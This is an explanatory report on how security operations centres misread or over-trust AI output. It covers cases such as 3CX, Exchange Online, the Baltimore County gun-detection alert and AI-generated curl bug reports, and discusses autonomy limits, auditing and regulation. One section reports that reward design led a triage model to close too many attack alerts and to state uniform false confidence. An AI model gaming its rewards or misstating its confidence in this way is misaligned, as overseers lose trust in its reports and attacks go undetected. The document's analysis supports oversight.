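Bono tested security analysts with planted errors, but only to measure over-reliance. The trial wasn't designed to show whether regularly planting errors makes analysts more careful. The practice might also make them distrust correct verdicts.

A SOC could use the same method to measure its own over-reliance. It would add a few alerts with known answers to the normal queue, attach wrong AI verdicts to them, and count how many the analysts corrected. It should also give some of the same alerts to analysts without the AI's verdict. Bono's control group, working without AI, still missed 17% of the wrongly dismissed attacks, so a team that measured only the 46% would blame the agent for missed attacks that are just hard to recognise.

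The sample of planted alerts has to be fairly large, because with 100 alerts a measured miss rate of 46% could be off by about ten points in either direction. The agent's past mistakes would make better test cases than invented ones, because the explanations it gave for them contain the kinds of error that analysts will meet. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted alerts and remove them before they trigger a real response.

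## Cases in which misread or misused AI output caused failures

A SOC knows the right answers in advance for test alerts it plants itself, but with real alerts, people often learn the right answer only after something has gone wrong, and usually only the organisation involved hears about it. The four cases below became public because the consequences reached outsiders. They can't show how often AI output leads to failures, or which cause is most common, because a SOC that wrongly closes an alert has little reason to publish the mistake and won't know about it if nobody finds the attacker.

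The cases show where someone could have stopped the error. In some, the model's output was wrong, while in others people drew the wrong conclusion from the output or acted on it without checking. Better models would therefore have prevented only some of these failures.

### 3CX: a correct alert taken for a false alarm

3CX, which makes software for phone calls over the internet, had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users in March 2023, according to Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*. That month it was hit by a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with a product before it reaches customers. The security company Elastic thought the attackers had probably used 3CX's update channel to replace harmless parts of its desktop app with malicious ones.

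On 22 March, SentinelOne (2023), whose product watches for attacks on individual computers, began to see a spike in alerts about 3CX's desktop app. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other security products were flagging it too. *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (BleepingComputer, 2023) reports that support staff suggested the alerts might be false positives. Goodin found that they took no action for a week.

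3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. In an email quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said the team had checked the app on VirusTotal, which gave it "the all clear", and got the same result when they tried again a few days later. He added that such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps" (apps for internet calls). 3CX realised how serious the breach was only when another security company, CrowdStrike, supplied the details.

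3CX checked the app on VirusTotal twice, but the result would probably have been the same whether or not the app was malicious. Few of VirusTotal's scanners would recognise a malicious file they had never seen, whereas the alerts concerned what the program did when it ran. Suppose 3CX initially put the chance of an attack at 5%, and a clean result was 98% likely for a genuine app and 90% likely for a new trojan. A clean result should then have lowered that estimate only to 4.6%. Repeating the lookup would add even less, because the same scanners are likely to make the same mistake.

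The app's digital signature did not help distinguish a real detection from a false alarm either. BleepingComputer examined a malicious copy signed on 3 March and confirmed that it carried the same 3CX certificate as older versions. The number of complaints was also inconclusive, since a false alarm about a new version would appear at many customers at once too.

The most useful clue was the app's behaviour. SentinelOne's product had reported a "penetration framework or shellcode", which are tools and code that attackers use to break into or control a machine. The malicious app also downloaded icon files from GitHub, a code-sharing site, with data hidden in them. A customer who saw the alert would have had trouble telling whether a phone app was supposed to do that, but 3CX's developers could have run the app on an isolated machine and compared its connections with the code they had written.

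#### Which alerts came from machine learning

SentinelOne described its 3CX alerts as "behavioral detections". Its product labels each alert with the engine that raised it. In a forum post about unrelated software, *Has something changed with the Desktop Central Agent Service regarding patch mgmt?*, a customer listed alerts labelled "Behavioral AI" and "On-Write Static AI". The 3CX alerts therefore very probably involved a trained model, although "Behavioral AI" could also include hand-written rules.

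The evidence is weaker for the other products. Sophos flagged two malicious versions of a component file as having a low reputation, but a reputation rating needn't involve machine learning.

| Company | What it reported | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | A "penetration framework or shellcode" | Very probably |
| ESET | A trojan, "Win64/Agent.CFM" | Unclear from the name |
| Sophos | A trojan, "Troj/Loader-AF", and files of low reputation | Unclear |
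| CrowdStrike | An urgent warning to investigate | The warning came from its threat-hunting service, which employs human analysts |

The case is therefore good evidence that people can dismiss a correct alert from an AI tool, but it doesn't show that 3CX's staff did so because AI was involved. They might also have dismissed the alert if it had come from a hand-written rule.

SentinelOne's product quarantined the malicious installers by default, so it protected customers who kept that setting. But Darktrace relays a finding by the security company Kaspersky that the attackers installed a further backdoor, routinely used by the North Korean group Lazarus, on a limited number of customers' systems.

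3CX now runs a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff promise to take up each alert with the company whose product raised it. If staff follow through, this would address the divided knowledge. In another thread on 3CX's forum, *False positive EDR System Alert*, staff told a customer to keep asking ESET for the cause of an alert, but closed it as a false positive because the customer had sent no update and nobody else had reported anything similar. The first victim of an attack would also have no similar reports to point to.

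### Exchange Online: a filter that was wrong about whole groups of messages

Microsoft's Exchange Online hosts email for organisations and uses machine learning to help filter out spam. For about 50 hours between 22 and 24 April 2025, its model marked legitimate emails as spam, particularly those with links to Adobe's websites, as described in TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. From 25 April, a model also wrongly quarantined emails from Gmail accounts, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online*, and Microsoft announced a fix on 2 May. A copy of Microsoft's notices in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025) also lists the service as restored that day.

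The filter acted on these verdicts before anyone saw them, so nobody misread them. The safeguard was the quarantine, which keeps messages so that someone can release them. But a person who isn't expecting an email has no reason to look for it there, and the sender may assume the recipient is slow to reply.

Microsoft blamed the Adobe errors on the messages' similarity to spam. Most mistakes a spam filter makes can be described that way, so the statement explains little. A useful explanation would identify which features the messages shared with spam and why the model had started to weight them so heavily.

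Random checks of the quarantine work well for scattered errors but can miss errors concentrated on one sender. Suppose a company receives 10,000 legitimate emails and 3,000 spam emails a day, and its filter catches all the spam but also quarantines ten legitimate emails. One morning it also starts quarantining all 50 daily emails from an important supplier. The share of legitimate email that gets through falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%. A random sample of 100 quarantined emails would contain about two legitimate ones, which a reviewer could easily put down to ordinary errors. A count by sender would show the supplier going from zero quarantined emails to 50 overnight.

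In February 2026, Exchange Online again quarantined legitimate emails, this time as suspected phishing, in an incident that lasted a week. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* groups it with the Gmail incident. The two would have looked much the same to customers, but in notice *EX1227432*, Microsoft gave the preliminary cause of the February incident as an updated rule about web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated attacks. Engineers can read and withdraw such a rule, but they can't simply delete the faulty part of a trained model.

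Besides fixing the rule, Microsoft had to resolve a fault in the unblocking process before it could release the quarantined messages. It disclosed the fault on 10 February.

### Baltimore County: a cancellation that the principal didn't see

This case comes from physical security, but the steps from alert to response resemble those in a SOC. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert software to look for guns in camera footage. In its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the school district says that its trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Other staff, including principals, receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

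On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. The district's timeline is short:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police representative review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
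| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. They allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

The model was wrong, and so were the Omnilert staff who checked the alert before forwarding it. The district's reviewers then caught the mistake in about two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived. Judged only by the final verdict, the system had worked.

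The Baltimore Banner, citing a report by Maryland's inspector general for education, explains why the principal still called. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which is easy to miss while zooming in on a phone. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after hearing that the police had cleared the school grounds.

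According to the complaint, the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, which wouldn't update if someone cancelled the alert. At the next step, the message became "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like an eyewitness report. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes the officers' doubts at the scene, which came after the armed response.

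The police department as an organisation had the correct information. Ten of the 15 people who received the notification worked there, and one of its representatives had helped to cancel the alert. But the local precinct, which was sending officers, apparently did not have that information.

#### Reading the figures and explanations

According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. The system's record gives reason to doubt that its scores were calibrated. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required such a call. A score of 90% can't have meant a 90% chance of a gun unless scores that high were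 very rare.

The lawsuit goes further and alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Those alerts resemble benign triggers more than outright mistakes.

Explanations also differ for why the software detected a gun. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. The inspector general put more emphasis on the position and angle of Allen's hand. CNN quoted Allen as saying he held the bag with "two hands and one finger out". All of these explanations are plausible, and someone could test them by darkening the bag or changing the hand in the image and running the detector again.

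The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias and noted that the software analyzes objects, not race. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. A detector can make more mistakes about some groups than others without receiving race as an input, so comparing false alerts across groups of students would be better evidence than the software's inputs.

#### What would have stopped the police response

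The district retrained its administrators and reminded them to contact the central safety office with any concerns. Training may help, though it relies on a worried principal remembering a procedure that is rarely needed. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes a more direct remedy in *Omnilert*. Cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone. The group has an interest in the case, but its proposal would have worked even though the principal missed the text. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found the district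 loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

### curl: reports from people who hadn't checked them

curl is a free tool for transferring data, and volunteers do much of the work of maintaining it. Until the end of January 2026, it had a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Language models made it easy to produce a report with a convincing description, a severity rating and the names of real functions in the code. Someone who couldn't read the code could submit one without knowing whether the flaw existed.

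The people who could judge the reports were curl's maintainers, and they generally did so correctly. The trouble was how much of their time it took. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January, or one every two hours and 17 minutes. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, wrote that some described genuine bugs and that the whole batch "took a good while" to deal with. None turned out to be a security vulnerability. (It's unclear how many of the seven came from a language model.)

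Stenberg had first tried other remedies, none of which tested whether a report was true. He asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned users, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked only to some extent.

The curl project then stopped paying for reports but still welcomed valid ones. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people an incentive to "make up" problems. Ending the payments should discourage people who submit reports in the hope of being paid, but it also removes a reward for careful researchers and won't deter anyone who sincerely believes a false report.

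A ban on AI would also have kept out useful submissions. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that had led to corrections. It also quotes a May 2026 update by Stenberg saying that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. curl was therefore objecting to unfounded reports, and AI could still be useful to people who were able to check its findings.

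The best check for a submitter is usually to reproduce the flaw. If a report claims that a certain input makes curl write outside its allotted memory, the submitter can build the current version, supply that input, and record what happens. Some real flaws are hard to reproduce, so a project that demanded a demonstration every time would lose a few good reports. But a submitter who tries and fails to reproduce a flaw should at least ask someone knowledgeable before calling it critical.

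### Classifying failures by mechanism

The same harm can call for quite different repairs, depending on whether the output was wrong and what happened to it next.

| Case | Was the tool's output right? | What let the error cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3CX | Yes | Staff relied on a second check that was unlikely to detect the attack |
| Exchange Online, 2025 | No | The filter acted before anyone could review its verdicts |
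| Baltimore County | No, but reviewers corrected it | The correction didn't reach the person who acted |
| curl | Often not | Submitters passed the output on without testing it |

A more accurate model could have prevented the Exchange Online errors and the Baltimore alert, but it would not have helped at 3CX, where the alert was already correct.

**Using a tool outside its working conditions** can lead to missed attacks as well as false alarms. In January 2025, a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student. The school's Omnilert gun detection software raised no alert before the shooting, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026). An injured student's lawsuit argues that Omnilert hadn't adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit the software. No court has ruled on that claim. If it is right,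 the absence of an alert meant only that the software had detected no gun in the parts of the school that its cameras showed clearly. Security detectors that have learned artefacts of their training data can similarly fail to raise alerts when they are moved to a new network.

Overly broad exclusions can be tempting when a tool keeps flagging legitimate software. The customer who listed SentinelOne's engine labels was trying to work out "what to change" after updates set off alerts. One option is to trust everything signed by the software's maker, but if a company had done this for 3CX, the exclusion would also have covered the malicious app, which had the same certificate. Excluding only one exact version of a file is safer, but the alerts may return with the next update. In the Gmail incident, an administrator could have recovered the missing messages by exempting all Gmail addresses from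 filtering, but anyone can open a Gmail account, including people who send phishing emails.

**Lost corrections** occur when someone changes a verdict in one place but the old verdict remains elsewhere. It remained in a screenshot in Baltimore County and in the quarantine in the February 2026 email incident. In a SOC, an analyst might reclassify an alert as benign while the firewall still blocks the address and the customer still has an email calling it malicious. A team can find such gaps by canceling a practice alert, then asking each recipient what they think its current status is.

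People who submit AI output unchecked leave the recipient to judge it, often without saying that nobody has done so yet. The curl reporters did this to the maintainers, and the Baltimore principal did something similar by forwarding the screenshot, though out of concern for safety rather than for a reward. The sender's name also makes the output look more reliable, because the recipient reasonably assumes that a principal or a security researcher has looked into it. A forwarded alert should therefore include the tool that raised it, its current status, and what the sender has personally confirmed, even if that is nothing so far.

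## Deciding what the AI may close or block, and keeping checks on it

Exchange Online's filter could quarantine emails before anyone had reviewed its verdicts, while Omnilert's software could only send an alert and leave people to decide whether to call the police. A SOC should decide separately for each action whether its own tools can take it before a person reviews the decision, because an agent that is good enough to search logs may not be good enough to isolate a server.

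### Authority for each action

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) instead gives a whole SOC one of five levels of autonomy. At Level 0 analysts handle every alert by hand, and at Level 4 AI runs most of the SOC while analysts audit it periodically. The labels can mislead. The framework calls Level 3 "human-in-the-loop", although AI agents at that level carry out tasks by themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the same phrase for agents that only make suggestions, according to Heaton's *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026). Buyers should therefore ask what a tool does when nobody responds.

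For each action, a SOC needs to weigh how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone could undo it, how much a delay would cost, and how good the evidence usually is. A reasonable starting point for an ordinary office network might be:

| Action | Harm if the AI is wrong | How people find out | Starting authority | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Private data exposed, or a system slowed down | Access logs | Automatic, with read-only access | The engineer who runs the agent, the same day |
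| Recommend | An analyst follows bad advice | The analyst's own checks | Automatic | The analyst, before anything happens |
| Close an alert | An attack continues | Often they don't, unless someone audits | Only for alert types that have passed a test | Any analyst, at any time |
| Isolate a laptop for 30 minutes | Someone can't work | The user phones | Automatic if the evidence is strong | The on-call analyst, within 10 minutes |
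| Isolate a server, delete data or block permanently | An outage or lost data | Quickly, but the damage may remain | A person approves first | The system's owner, before the action |

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent that can take reversible actions, such as ending a live session, on its own but needs a person's permission for irreversible ones, such as wiping data. The agent also has to write a script to undo each action. It first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server, which other machines need to look up addresses. These precautions are useful, but a reversible action can still do harm before it is undone, for example if a hospital's server is disconnected for an hour.

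Closing an alert deserves stricter conditions than its reversibility suggests. It is technically the easiest action to reverse, since an analyst can undo it with one click. But when an attack is wrongly dismissed, nobody complains as a wrongly isolated user would, so the analyst has no reason to reopen the alert. AIDA, for example, has a stricter rule for dismissing alerts.

The faster people can reverse an AI's action, the more authority it makes sense to give it. Suppose that isolating a machine without waiting for a review saves $5,000 if the attack is real, and that wrongly isolating a payment server costs $100,000 an hour. If a mistake takes an hour to reverse, automatic isolation is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 95%, by the same kind of cost comparison that sets an escalation threshold. If someone can reverse it in six minutes, the threshold falls to 67%. For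 a laptop whose user would lose $50 of work during an hour of isolation, the threshold is about 1%.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) similarly proposes that more severe actions should require more confidence that the rules permit them, and that a system at the boundary of its authority should ask a person. The SOC then has to decide what happens if nobody answers. One option is an isolation that expires unless someone renews it.

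*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people should decide in advance which actions need review and which nobody may delegate, write the decisions down, and revisit them as conditions change. In its example, a defence agent may contain a threat quickly and temporarily, but an operator has to confirm any lasting change. The written policy should name a person or role for every shift, so that someone can override the agent at any hour.

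### Two simulations that point in opposite directions

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated attacks on a 200-person company and compared ways of responding to them. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, a language model isolated the affected account or machine if it judged the alert malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, closed alerts it judged benign, and sent the rest to a person.

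| Policy | Attacks contained (of 73) | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| The model isolates or closes | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

The detection stage had found only 39 of the 73 attacks, so neither policy could act on the other 34. Of the 39, people contained 32 and the automatic policy 17. The most likely reason for the difference is that the model closed alerts about real attacks. In the study's triage tests, two Gemini models closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39.

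The median times cover different attacks. The median for automatic containment covers only the 17 attacks that automation contained, which were probably among the clearest, so it doesn't show that automation would have contained the others 20 minutes sooner.

The model took 16 actions a day, two of them wrongful, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the stated confidence required for an action to 0.95 reduced this to 14 a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. The change achieved little, since over the day and a half counted there were two wrongful actions instead of three.

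Two assumptions matter a lot here. Canale gave the simulated reviewers a realistic delay but describes no error rate, so they may have recognised every attack they reached. The simulated company also suffered about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the automatic policy would make about one correct isolation a week but still two wrongful ones a day.

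Canale then tested a design that set limits in advance on what the model could close. Fixed rules sent the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations, the detection stage found 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and missed none, while false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. A better detection stage explains much of the improvement, but the model missed four attacks when Canale replayed its answers without the limits. In three new simulations with the limits in place, the model missed four of the 23 attacks it decided.

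A mathematical model seems to support less human review of alerts. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (September 2026) calculated how detection and false alarms change as analysts review a larger share of the alerts from three AI-assisted detectors. When analysts reviewed about 12% of alerts, the modelled system detected 97.1% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, the false alarm rate fell to 0.7%, but detection also fell, to 88.5%.

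With r as the share of alerts that analysts review, the model is:

detection = 0.9836 × [0.90r + (1 − r)]

false alarms = 0.143 × [0.05r + (1 − r)]

The 0.90 means that analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review, and the 0.05 means that they wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. The (1 − r) means that every alert they don't review triggers an automatic response that always works. Under these assumptions, review can only lower detection, so the fall follows from the setup and isn't a finding about analysts.

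Reviewing every alert may still be worthwhile. Attacks make up 2% of events in the model, so 10,000 events include 200 attacks. Across those events, reviewing all alerts misses about 17 more attacks than reviewing 12% of alerts, but it prevents about 1,170 wrongful responses. Leaving aside the analysts' time, full review is better unless a missed attack is at least 68 times as bad as a wrongful response.

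Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share of alerts to review is somewhere between none and all, but their formulas don't support this. Both formulas are linear, so each additional review gives up the same amount of detection for the same reduction in false alarms. If reviewing some alerts is worthwhile, then, so is reviewing all of them. A middle share could be best if analysts reviewed the most doubtful alerts first, but in the model they pick alerts at random.

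The two simulations disagree mainly because they treat unreviewed alerts differently. Canale's language model closes many of them, while Aljumaily and colleagues' system acts on all of them. In many SOCs, unreviewed alerts stay in the queue. If the formula counted those as missed, detection would rise from about 11% when analysts review 12% of alerts to 88.5% when they review all of them.

### The case for more autonomy, and for less

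Without an AI, often nobody would assess an alert. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Dropzone sells AI for SOCs, so it benefits from such figures. But if they are roughly right, an agent that investigated the neglected alerts and caught half of the attacks in them would be a clear improvement. A SOC can get this benefit without letting the agent close any alerts that analysts would otherwise open.

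Speed is the other main argument. The attacker at the Illinois research centre began downloading files two minutes after connecting. A review half an hour later would have been too late to prevent that, and so would an automatic response after nine minutes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that attackers use AI to shorten the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. An NCSC plan reported by Futurescot depends on six capabilities, including AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time and at scale. Some of the six still require research.

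But automated mistakes can spread as fast as automated defences. A faulty filter blocks a supplier's emails for every customer, whereas an analyst who misjudges them blocks only a few. An attacker who works out what triggers an isolation could trigger one on purpose to disrupt the company. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* notes that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One difference is that attackers lose little if their agent breaks the victim's network, but defenders have to keep it running.

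The need for local knowledge is another reason for caution. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers. The experts welcomed AI for monitoring and for analysing large amounts of data, but thought people should consider the organisation's circumstances when making final decisions. Managers may know less than analysts about how alerts get closed, but their concern is consistent with the cases where a fact about the company decided the verdict.

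The need to act quickly is a reason to let a tool isolate a laptop briefly, but not to let it close an alert, because a benign alert can wait. A high volume of alerts is a reason to let a tool close them, provided that someone checks a sample.

### Auditing closed alerts

If analysts investigate a random sample of 300 closed alerts and find no attacks, up to about 1% of all the closures could still be wrong. This is the 95% upper bound, because if 1% of closures were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no wrong closures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a tool that closes 10,000 alerts a month, up to about 100 of those closures could be wrong.

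When a sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. If one of the 300 checked closures is wrong, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

These bounds assume that the auditors recognise every attack they see. At the miss rates in Bono's phishing trial (17% without the AI's verdict and 46% with it), the upper bound would be 1.2% for auditors who can't see the tool's verdict and 1.8% for those who can. Auditors should therefore start from the alert and the logs, and open the tool's report only after reaching their own conclusion.

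If the 300 alerts are spread evenly over 30 types, each type gets only ten checks, and ten checks without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. A SOC can check more alerts of the types where a missed attack would do the most harm, then weight the results by how common each type is to get the overall error rate.

An AI can wrongly close an alert without missing the attack behind it. In three of the simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed traces of an attack, but it missed no attacks because each one had set off at least one other alert. Auditors should record both wrong closures and missed attacks, since the next attack may set off only one alert.

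The team should decide before the audit how it will respond to a bad result. For instance, after a single missed attack, it could suspend automatic closing for that type of alert until someone has found the cause and searched for earlier closures with the same reasoning. The audit should take place within a day or so of the closures, while the team may still be able to stop any attack it finds.

### Overrides, planted attacks and updates

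An override rate, the share of a tool's decisions that people reverse, is very easy to collect but hard to interpret. If analysts reversed 8% of verdicts in January and 2% in June, the tool may have improved or the analysts may have stopped checking. A team can tell which by planting alerts with wrong verdicts, because analysts who still check will keep correcting them.

The rate should also be calculated separately for each kind of verdict. Analysts at the university SOC changed a third of the Companion's verdicts but none of its 38 benign ones, so an overall figure would have revealed nothing about wrong benign verdicts, the errors most likely to hide an attack.

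Planted attacks can test the tool as well as the analysts. Canale proposes replaying simulated attacks every night and raising a warning if any result is more than three standard deviations worse than usual. The test has to include attacks that nobody used to tune the system, because a test with only familiar attacks can overstate how many the tool detects. In Canale's first three simulations, the recommended design detected 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types (17%).

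A tool that is allowed to close some type of alert because it passed tests should lose that permission when the vendor changes the model, until the new version passes the same tests. The SOC can run the new version alongside the old one for a while, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Each test needs several runs, since an agent can give different verdicts on the same alert.

Performance can also change without an update. Canale tested a malware detector with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In two of the following eleven months, it flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of them. A standard measure of how well it ranked files stayed almost perfect throughout, so a team that watched only that measure would have missed the change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring for this drift and testing how the team would work if the AI failed. Such testing matters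 more as the AI takes over more of the queue.

### Wrong closures as training data

Many tools learn from past decisions, so a wrong closure can cause more wrong closures. Suppose a new kind of attack causes 20 of 1,000 alerts of one type, and the tool closes all 1,000 as benign. If the vendor retrains the tool on those labels, it learns to treat the attack as harmless. If the vendor also tests it on those labels, it scores 100% and appears to have improved, even though it misses all 20 attack alerts.

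A SOC can prevent this by recording who decided each case and on what evidence, and by excluding from the training data any alerts that only the tool has judged, as Sophos did. Labels from people who saw the tool's verdict first are better than the tool's own labels, but they aren't independent of it. The random audit is a good source of labels because analysts investigate the audited alerts from scratch. If an audit overturns a closure, someone has to correct the label in the training data as well as in the ticket.

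Rewards can teach a model to close too many alerts even when the labels are right. Canale trained a small model to triage alerts. It got 1 point for closing a harmless alert, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to review, and 0 for sending a harmless alert to review. If p is the chance of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p points on average and reviewing earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. A SOC that would escalate at a 0.1% chance of an attack would want very different rewards.

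Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had never seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six training runs, some of which used modified settings. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause but couldn't confirm it, and a penalty five times as large had mixed effects. A rule that required a confidence of 0.9 before closing an alert had no effect, because the model gave 0.9 with every answer, as every example in its earlier training had.

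### What laws and official guidance require

Most of the official texts are voluntary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance of May 2026 comes closest to setting rules for a SOC. It recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system, and limits autonomous actions to narrow, preapproved and reversible ones. Even a brief isolation changes a system's state, so the guidance is best read as making approval the default and preapproved actions the exceptions. It also suggests questions for vendors, such as how the product communicates uncertainty and what it does when a data source is unavailable. The UK's NCSC co-wrote the guidance, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*.

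As summarised by the law firm CMS, the NCSC's *Intelligent security tools* (2019) asks whether an organisation needs to understand how a tool reaches its decisions and, if it can't, how it will manage the risk. It doesn't insist that tools be explainable. It also says that whoever is responsible for intervening should feel empowered to do so, and warns that feedback from operators can introduce bias.

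In August 2026 the NCSC added interim guidance on AI agents in general, which formal guidance will replace. It recommends deciding how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the guidance also calls for an emergency shutdown and logs that link each action to a particular system or user. Separate joint guidance, in an NCSC article republished by New Business, advises using agents only for low-risk tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out letting an agent close most alerts about important systems.

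The UK government's *AI cyber security* collection includes a voluntary code of practice, published in January 2025. The code mainly covers protecting AI systems from attack, but under one of its principles, on human responsibility, developers should make outputs easy for people to assess. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile is also voluntary, and one of its three parts covers using AI for defence.

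The EU AI Act is binding, but its relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that describe the systems' accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it.

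Most SOC tools probably fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but recital 55, which helps to interpret the list, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats is a harder case, because the list also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list, so a company with such a tool should check the current text of the Act for the start date.
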